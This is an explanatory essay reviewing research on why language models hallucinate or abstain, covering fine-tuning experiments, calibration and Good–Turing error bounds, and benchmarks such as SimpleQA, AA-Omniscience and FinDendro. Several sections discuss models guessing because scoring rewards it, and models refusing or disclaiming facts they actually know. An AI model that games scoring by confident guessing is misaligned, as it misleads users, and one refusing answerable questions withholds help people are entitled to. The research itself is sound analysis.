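In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions made from Wikidata, such as where a town is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model and classed the fact as unknown if none was correct. This was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

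The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the fine-tuning set. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts and had become worse at answering other questions. When the fine-tuning set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly was 96% at the early stop and 56% after 50 passes.

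A simple formula described the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where accuracy is a percentage, k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Each additional tenth of the set that consists of fitted unknown facts lowers accuracy by 0.83 points. The harm extended to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning set at all. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general habit of giving answers without stored knowledge to support them.

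Other mechanisms could contribute. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning their small model on new people quickly damaged what it had stored about the old ones. Increased guessing and the loss of stored facts can produce the same wrong answers.

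Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The table converts their percentages into outcomes per 100 test questions, for a fine-tuning set of half known and half unknown facts.

| Answers used for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, early stop | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know", early stop | 36 | 22 | 41 |
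| Correct answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

At the early stop, learning to abstain removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones per 100 questions, so the model declined some questions it could have answered. Many of the "Unknown" facts may have been in PaLM 2's pretraining data, which Google keeps secret, even though the model could not recall them. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to abstain when recall fails, whatever the reason.

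Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) better isolated the effect of the fine-tuning answers in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on the same TriviaQA questions and changed only which questions had "I don't know" as the answer. A question counted as unfamiliar if the original model usually got it wrong.

| Fine-tuning questions answered "I don't know" | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
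|---|---|
| None | More wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | More "I don't know" |
| The same number, chosen at random | "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

All the copies had the same pretraining, and so the same pretraining coverage. Refusals from the copy in the second row give some evidence about what the model knows, unlike refusals from the copy in the third row.

Kang and colleagues explain that a model being fine-tuned on an unfamiliar question has nothing specific to connect the question to its answer. The best it can do is learn what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. In a multiple-choice version, they made the answer B for half of the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions and C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split.

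Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, the model received 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but abstained when abstaining carried no penalty. Developers can therefore make refusals common or rare without changing the pretraining text.

Each of these experiments used one older model and mostly short answers, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. The basic finding, that refusal is a trained behavior, does not depend on those sizes, because one model with fixed pretraining is enough to show it.

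### Refusal rates on the same encyclopedia

Finished chat models also differ in this habit. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and put them to 13 models. They assumed that all the models had trained on Wikipedia. The filtering for Olmo 3 shows that this may not hold for every page, but the questions came only from pages marked as good quality, which developers are probably more likely to keep. The table gives outcomes per 100 questions, and "wrong" includes answers that the grading model could not verify.

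| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57 | 19 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 30 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 53 | 43 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1 | 24 | 75 |

The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters are the most useful pair to compare, since they are the same size and probably had much the same pretraining. Per 100 questions, the later model refused 32 fewer and gave about 10 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. A user who treated refusals as a sign of missing coverage would have concluded that the earlier model was trained on far less of Wikipedia.

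These rates also limit how strongly a refusal can indicate that a fact was missing from the training data. Even if Llama 3.1 8B refused every question on an uncovered fact, a refusal would multiply the odds that a fact was missing by only 1/0.83, or 1.2, raising even odds to a 55% chance. For GPT-4o the multiplier could be as high as 24, but only if it also refused every such question, which the Wikipedia questions cannot show.

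### Questions about things that do not exist

To measure how often a model refuses questions about facts missing from its training text, researchers need questions whose answers cannot have been in that text. They can write some about events after the model's cutoff and many more about made-up subjects.

Bang and colleagues invent names in two ways. For animals, plants and medicines, they combine parts of real names, as in "Penapis lusitanica", and check that the result is not in a reference list. For businesses, events and products, they ask language models to make up names, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The researchers then ask the model under test to describe the named thing. They count any specific information it gives as a hallucination.

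Abstention rates on invented names may overstate how often a model would abstain on a real topic that its training missed. A model may decline to describe "Penapis lusitanica" because the combination of words is strange, while the name of an obscure basketball league consists of familiar words, which makes a plausible guess easier.

*RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) instead uses whole invented documents. The team paid a company whose writers produced 17,954 articles about imaginary people and events. The articles are about 1,000 words each and include news reports, company policies and local stories. Other workers wrote five questions for each article, 89,770 in all. About a fifth of the questions cannot be answered even with the article.

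Without the articles, models could answer almost none of the questions. GPT-4o's reply exactly matched the reference answer on 0.7% of the answerable questions, compared with 86% on TriviaQA, also without documents. Llama 3 70B scored 0.6% and 78%. GPT-3.5 scored 35% on a looser measure, the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply, but much of that came from long replies that happened to share words with the reference.

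Monteiro and colleagues tested abstention on the questions that the articles do not answer, telling the models to reply "UNANSWERABLE" when they did not know. Every model gave this reply less often without the article than with it. The models were thus more likely to invent an answer when they had to rely on memory, as they do in a simple question test.

Some of the questions could be answered, at least in part, from general knowledge. One asks what a banshee is an omen of, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it foretells death, as in Irish and Scottish folklore. Another asks what an imaginary Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep and mental health, and general knowledge was enough to produce most of the answer. Some articles also show signs of machine writing. Twenty-five end with notes such as one saying that the conclusion is missing "as per user request", and 130 contain unfilled blanks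 such as "[Region]". Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have helped to write some of the text, despite instructions not to use them. Such text may be easier for a model to predict than human writing.

### What publication does to invented facts

Once an invented document is online, crawlers can collect it and later models may learn its contents. Monteiro and colleagues tried to delay this by releasing their articles in five batches between June 2024 and June 2025. They treated the first batch as exposed even before its release because they had sent it to commercial models during their tests.

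They also proposed detecting exposure with the *leakage gap*, which is a model's score on the first batch minus its score on the latest one. The batches are alike in content, so a model that has trained on neither should score about the same on both, while one that has trained only on the first should score higher on it. But the latest batch came out in June 2025, a year before the stated cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1. A model that recent could have trained on all five batches and therefore show no gap.

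Bang and colleagues generate new names and questions for each evaluation instead of reusing a fixed set. For the Wikipedia questions, scores varied little across three runs, with an average standard deviation of less than 1.01 percentage points. However, their published examples are no longer reliable tests. They state in the paper that Storyhouse does not exist, so a model trained on the paper could correctly reject the name because its training covered it.

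Fictional text that models may have trained on can still be used to show that a particular model did. One RepLiQA article describes a ransomware attack on the imaginary Greenfield University on 15 October 2023. If a model names that attack with search off, it almost certainly trained on the article or on something that quotes it, because no real event could have supplied the answer.

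## Why models guess when data are thin, and when abstaining pays

The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained gave confident, specific answers about invented people who were not in its training data. Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and their colleagues developed a theory of why pretraining produces such guesses, how many to expect, and why post-training often fails to remove them. The theory is relevant to web counts as well as refusals because it predicts that guessing on a topic depends on how many of its facts appear only once in the training data, not on how much text there is about the topic.

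### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extend the idea to the statements a model produces. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for all the statements it produces with roughly the same probability, that probability matches how often those statements occur, on average, in the kind of text it trained on. This differs from the confidence in the league study, which was a percentage the models gave when asked.

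A calibrated model can be wrong very often. People regularly state someone's birthday in writing, so a calibrated model does so about as often, even when the birthday was not in its training text. In those cases it cannot tell the right date from the other 364, so almost every date it gives is false.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set a probability threshold and measure what share of a model's output consists of statements to which the model gives a probability above it. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is the difference between this share and the same share for the training text. If δ is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would improve the model's predictions. Training that rewards good prediction therefore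 tends to shrink δ. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

### Estimating what the text left out

The *singleton rate* is S/N, where N is the number of times the training text states a fact of some kind, such as a birthday, and S is the number of such facts that it states exactly once.

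This is also the *Good–Turing estimate*, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one of the N statements at random, its fact is missing from the remaining text only if the statement was a singleton, which has probability S/N. The next question is in almost the same position as the removed statement, so the singleton rate estimates the chance that the question concerns a fact missing from the training text. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/N.

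Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. These singletons stand in for birthdays that the text never states. The ideal model in the theory remembers everything it has read, even once, so the prediction doesn't imply errors on the singletons themselves. Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that real models forget many facts mentioned only once, which would add to the errors that the theory predicts.

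### The lower bound on errors

For a pretrained model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ S/N − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here err is the share of the model's replies that are false, and E is the number of wrong answers available for each question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). For birthdays, E is 364. The second term is small when there are many possible wrong answers, and the third is small when there is a great deal of text.

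The proof uses the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The test is a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. In general,

err ≥ 2 × (the classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid replies to any question. Here V is 2, because both the right answer and "I don't know" are valid. When the training text lacks a fact, nothing distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones, so the classifier does no better than a coin toss. A coin toss is wrong half the time, and doubling that gives the whole share of questions about missing facts, which the singleton rate estimates.

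The true minimum error rate cannot be much higher than this bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text. On other questions, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With enough training text, its error rate on birthdays is at most about 364/365 of the singleton rate.

All this assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. It also assumes that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list, so that no other fact helps to predict it. Errors in the text or unusual questions would probably raise the error rate. Predictable facts would lower it. A basketball score, for example, is partly predictable because most winning scores fall within a fairly narrow range.

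A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because abstaining raises δ. Suppose the singleton rate is 30%, and a model answers every question whose answer it has read and replies "I don't know" to the rest. It makes no errors, but it abstains where people would have written an answer, so its output no longer matches the training text. δ rises to about 0.3, and the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues argue, against some other writers, that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had pretraining but no post-training. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

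### How a larger topic can have a higher error floor

In a made-up example, the training text states facts about amateur football 1,000 times, and 300 of these are match results that each appear in only one local report. It states facts about a small professional league 200 times, but most pages repeat the same champions and club names, so only 10 facts appear once. The singleton rates are 30% for amateur football and 5% for the league, so a calibrated model should be wrong about amateur football six times as often. Ranking the topics by hit count would give the opposite order, because amateur football has five times as much text.

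These numbers only illustrate the idea, because the guarantee needs far more text. With N = 1,000, the third term of the bound is about 2.4, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. If both topics had 100,000 times as much text and the same singleton rates, the guaranteed minimum error rates would be 28% and 1.4%, assuming perfect calibration and 364 possible wrong answers to each question.

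N also counts statements, not distinct facts. If amateur football had 1,000 distinct facts and 300 of them appeared once, the other 700 would each appear at least twice, so N would be at least 1,700 and the singleton rate at most 18%. The rate could be much lower if the text repeated some facts hundreds of times, but a user who asked about matches at random would seldom ask about those facts.

This is consistent with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises with the number of documents that link a question to its answer. But more documents about a whole topic may repeat facts already in the training data or add new ones that each appear once. It is an open question how often real topics behave like the made-up pair. Kalai and Vempala offer only guesses, for example that half of online posts about who ate what for lunch, and where, might state a fact that appears nowhere else.

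### When answering pays

Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues showed that post-training can move a model away from calibration by teaching it to abstain. Whether abstaining improves the model's score depends on how the test treats wrong answers.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever q is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns about 1/365 of a point.

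Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q),

which is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. To make answering pay only above a chosen t, a test must set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that is 60% sure of the Finnish score should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3, though its knowledge is the same in both cases.

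Whether a model refuses a harmless question therefore depends on how likely its best answer is to be right and how high its threshold for answering is.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examines ten tests from popular leaderboards. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user should get a 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors a 5 or 6, so WildBench may also reward guessing. The researchers argue that developers choose models, data and training methods partly by such scores, and that this keeps models guessing.

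### Changing refusals with one sentence

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length before replying, declined more questions than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. It suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it does not know an answer.

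Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they abstain. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini 24%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, so their error rates were 26% and 75%.

Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they told the model that only correct answers earn credit and prompted it to make its best guess. GPT-5-mini is the newer model in their results.

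| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's refusals without changing its stored knowledge. GPT-5-mini was the less accurate of the two models when it could abstain, but the more accurate when both guessed. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

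This matters for the simple question test. In the league study, ChatGPT-5-mini refused far more often than Gemini 3 Flash, but a different sentence in the prompt might have made their refusal rates much closer.

In the same work, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four larger models, first without mentioning any penalty and then with scoring rules equivalent to a stated penalty. The table's last two columns give the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

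| Model | Right, no penalty mentioned | Score, penalty not mentioned | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model scored better when told the rules, and all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

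The researchers also tried to reduce hallucinations by having a model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty of 1, this raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Under ordinary scoring it lowered all four, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

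The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote candidate questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for current models. The models have no web access and are prompted to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

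Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. The main score is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

which runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so the implied threshold is 50%. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The benchmark's *hallucination rate* has a narrower meaning than the name suggests:

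hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not among all questions or all answers.

The table shows four models from the first round of results in November 2025. Some entries are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
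| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5's share of wrong answers was ten percentage points higher. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than either. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5 and fewer than half as many wrong ones. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models.

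High accuracy can also outweigh a high hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that it answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of roughly 85%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which answered most often of the four models in the league study, ranked third for accuracy in March 2026, at 54%, according to Artificial Analysis.

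Accuracy then rose quickly, but in each of the three months below, a less accurate model had the lowest hallucination rate.

| 2026 | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| August | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The April and August figures come from earlier versions of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and the December figures come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The later version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so accuracy rose more than the figures show. The Fable models ran with another model as a fallback, which may have supplied some of the answers.

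MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters judging by its name, is tiny compared with the leading models. In December, LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, came third with a hallucination rate of 8%. Models this small store far fewer facts than the largest ones, so such low rates must come mainly from refusing to answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the opposite case. Its accuracy of 79% and net score (the index's new name) of 67 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and abstained or was partly right on about 9%. Its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%, even though few of its answers were wrong. If it learned the answers to one in nine of the questions in that 9% and made no new errors, the rate would rise to 12/20, or 60%. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare between models whose accuracy differs greatly.

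### Objections to the theory

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that invented references are an awkward case for their bound. A published paper usually appears in several indexes, on its authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet Niimi found that models invent many references. Kalai and Vempala reply that the bound gives only a minimum and does not rule out other causes, such as a model with too little capacity to store every reference it has read. A low singleton rate therefore does not guarantee correct answers.

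Kalai and Vempala answer another objection, that facts on the web may never appear only once. They say that developers remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. They suggest that the minutes of public meetings contain many facts that appear only once.

The result depends on its assumptions more than its short form suggests. In the 2023 version, the strongest bound requires that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about frequency, the bound weakens as the training text grows. It stops being informative once the number of training documents exceeds |U|/K − 1, where |U| is the number of possible statements missing from the text and K limits how many statements are true.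 For birthdays, with 365 possible dates per person, this takes only a few hundred documents. The 2025 version avoids this problem by assuming that right answers are random, which is reasonable for birthdays but less so for facts with partial patterns. Even so, Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

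The claim that test scores keep models guessing has weaker support. The experiment with two answers shows which version of a model a given score would favour, not why existing models guess. OpenAI built both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini while the same accuracy tests were popular, yet o4-mini almost never abstained and GPT-5-mini abstained more than half the time. Scoring may encourage guessing, but developers can evidently do a lot to resist it. Some incentives are also changing. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' main ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it.

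Kalai and colleagues argue that even with better search, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find an answer. They propose that tests state their penalties for wrong answers in the prompt, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere. In the 2026 version, they concede that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. Tests that leave the penalty unstated are closer to ordinary use, and with suitable scoring they could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be.

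## Whether a refusal means the fact was missing

To judge whether a refusal means the fact was missing from training, we need to know how often the model refuses questions about missing facts and how often it refuses questions about covered ones. Researchers seldom measure both rates for the same model. One recent test comes close by using financial facts, because their dates show roughly whether the model could have read about them.

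### What models say they know about dated facts

Analysts test a model's forecasting by asking it to predict past prices, but the test is worthless if the model can recall what happened. Some analysts therefore ask the model what it can already recall. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FinDendro to find out whether analysts can trust the reply.

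FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. These are 1,353 monthly figures such as the inflation rate, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The models answer without web search.

In the *value question* for each fact, the model must choose the right figure from four spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For the interest rate, the choices are raised, lowered and unchanged. A second question offers the same values, each paired with a claim, either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess. In a third, the model makes a prediction, again with similar paired claims, and a fourth adds an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the month before.

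Two controls stop models from scoring well without remembering anything. Many monthly figures hardly move, so Qian and colleagues excluded from the accuracy score the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating last month's value. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over the three outcomes, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" only one third. This leaves 1,007 numerical facts and 333 rate outcomes, on which guessing would score

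(1,007 × 0.25 + 333 × 0.33) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

| Model | Right on the value question | Said it knew | Right when it said it knew | Right when it said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

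GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it had denied knowing, more than twice the chance rate. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. The two small Qwen models instead claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored little better than chance.

The gap between GPT-5's 76% and 38% is slightly exaggerated, because the first figure covers only the 1,340 controlled facts and the second covers all 2,226. GPT-5 answered that it knew about 45% of the controlled facts. The multiple-choice format probably explains some of the remaining gap. Picking $55.51 out of four prices is easier than producing it, and "I don't know" is an accurate answer from a model that can only pick it out. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which used open questions, GPT-5-mini was seldom right when told to guess.

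How often GPT-5 claimed to know a fact also depended heavily on the kind of fact. It got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them, while its claims about interest rate decisions were close to its accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%. The same instruction cut Llama's claims from 63% to zero. It raised DeepSeek's from 37% to 46%, again with little change in accuracy. A model can therefore deny knowing a fact it has stored because of the prompt's wording or the type of question.

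### Where knowledge ends and where claims end

Qian and colleagues also estimated the date at which each model's knowledge runs out. If B is a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and C is the chance rate, its knowledge ends in the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above

C + ½(B − C).

The model's claimed knowledge ends in the last quarter for which the share of facts it claims to know stays above half the 2015 to 2020 level.

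| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff its maker gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama-3.3-70B's output still indicated knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. Its training text runs to December 2023 and so probably contained many of the figures from those quarters, but the model had not stored them well enough to choose the right one. When Qian and colleagues lowered the thresholds from a half to a third, this gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

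Qian and colleagues also tested 11 small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date between 2014 and 2022, so nobody had to guess where their training ended. The models often picked the first option whatever the question was, so they were scored by which value they gave the highest probability. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% on both sides of every cutoff. The largest difference was four percentage points, which could easily be chance. For models this small, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the date falls inside the training period.

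### How much a disclaimer is worth

The *likelihood ratio* of a reply is how often a model gives that reply on missing facts divided by how often it does so on covered facts. Multiplying the odds that a fact was missing by this ratio gives the updated odds after the reply. FinDendro allows a rough estimate of the ratio if facts from inside a model's measured knowledge window stand in for covered facts and later facts stand in for missing ones. The last two columns show the chance that a fact is from after the window, assuming even odds before the reply.

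| Model | Disclaimed inside the window | Disclaimed after it | Likelihood ratio | Chance after a disclaimer | Chance after a claim to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 100% | 2.2 | 68% | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 96% | 1.7 | 63% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 97% | 1.6 | 62% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 78% | 3.5 | 78% | 22% |

For the first three models, a claim to know a fact is strong evidence that it came from inside the window, but a disclaimer is weak evidence that it didn't. GPT-5 claimed to know at most one of the 231 facts from after its window, so its claim to know a fact is nearly conclusive evidence that the fact came from inside the window. A disclaimer raises the chance that a fact came from after the window only from 50% to 68%, because GPT-5 also disclaimed nearly half of the facts from inside it. If the chance started at 10%, a disclaimer would raise it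 to 19%.

Llama has the highest ratio, but its disclaimers are probably not the most informative. Its window ends in mid-2021, two and a half years before its training text ends, so that text probably included many of the facts counted as missing. Its ratio therefore measures how well a disclaimer separates the period the model retained from the period it did not.

Some facts inside the window may also have been missing from the training text, which would make the ratios too low. If a tenth of the facts inside GPT-5's window were missing and it disclaimed all of them, then it disclaimed 40% of the covered facts, and the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 2.2.

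There is probably a larger error in the opposite direction for the obscure facts that users ask about. GPT-5 states its cutoff almost correctly, so it may disclaim figures from 2025 because the date is too recent. A question about an obscure match in 2009 contains no such clue. If GPT-5 disclaimed only 70% of such missing facts, the ratio would be about 1.5, and a refusal would raise the probability that the fact was missing from 50% to 60%. The Pleias model in *It's All Training* had a higher ratio, 3.4, but its training included practice in abstaining.

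The ratio also varies between types of fact. Since GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices, it must have disclaimed about 94% of those inside its window. That makes the ratio for a share price about 1.06, so a disclaimer about one provides almost no evidence. Asking more questions of the same type doesn't help much. Three independent disclaimers with a ratio of 2.2 each would turn even odds into a 91% chance, but disclaimers about share prices share a cause, so the second and third add little to the first.

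Checking the model's answer to the value question helps more. GPT-5 was right on 75% of the disclaimed facts inside its window and 33% of those after it. It both disclaimed a fact and got it wrong 11.5% of the time inside the window (0.46 × 0.25) and 67% of the time after it, a ratio of 5.8. That ratio raises even odds that the fact was missing to an 85% chance. When GPT-5 disclaimed a fact but got it right, the ratio was about 1, so the disclaimer was not evidence either way. The check adds little for GPT-4o, where a disclaimer with a wrong answer has a ratio of only about 1.7, because GPT-4o could not identify most of the facts it disclaimed inside its window.

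### Measuring refusals by asking twice

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also compares a model's refusals with the answers it would otherwise have given, to measure how well it chooses which questions to refuse. The model may first answer or decline each question. The researchers then repeat only the declined questions, with a prompt that asks for an answer every time, to see whether the model would have been wrong.

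The *Refusal Index* is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question than an easier one, and an index of 0 means its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

A single reply doesn't reveal a probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from four counts. Each question was either refused or answered in the first pass, and the model's answer to it, from whichever pass, was either right or wrong. They assume that two hidden scores with bell-shaped distributions lie behind these outcomes. The model refuses when one score passes a threshold and errs when the other does. They find the correlation ρ between the scores that best fits the four counts and convert it with

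Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

In a made-up example, a model refuses 150 of 300 questions. It gets 50 of the 150 it answers wrong, and 100 of the 150 it refused wrong when prompted to answer them. The best fit is ρ = 0.5, which gives an index of 0.48. The model refuses 67% of the questions it would get wrong and 33% of those it would get right, so a refusal doubles the odds that its answer would have been wrong.

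Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on SimpleQA. Five are in the table.

| Model | Refused | Right | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 5% | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 0.28 |

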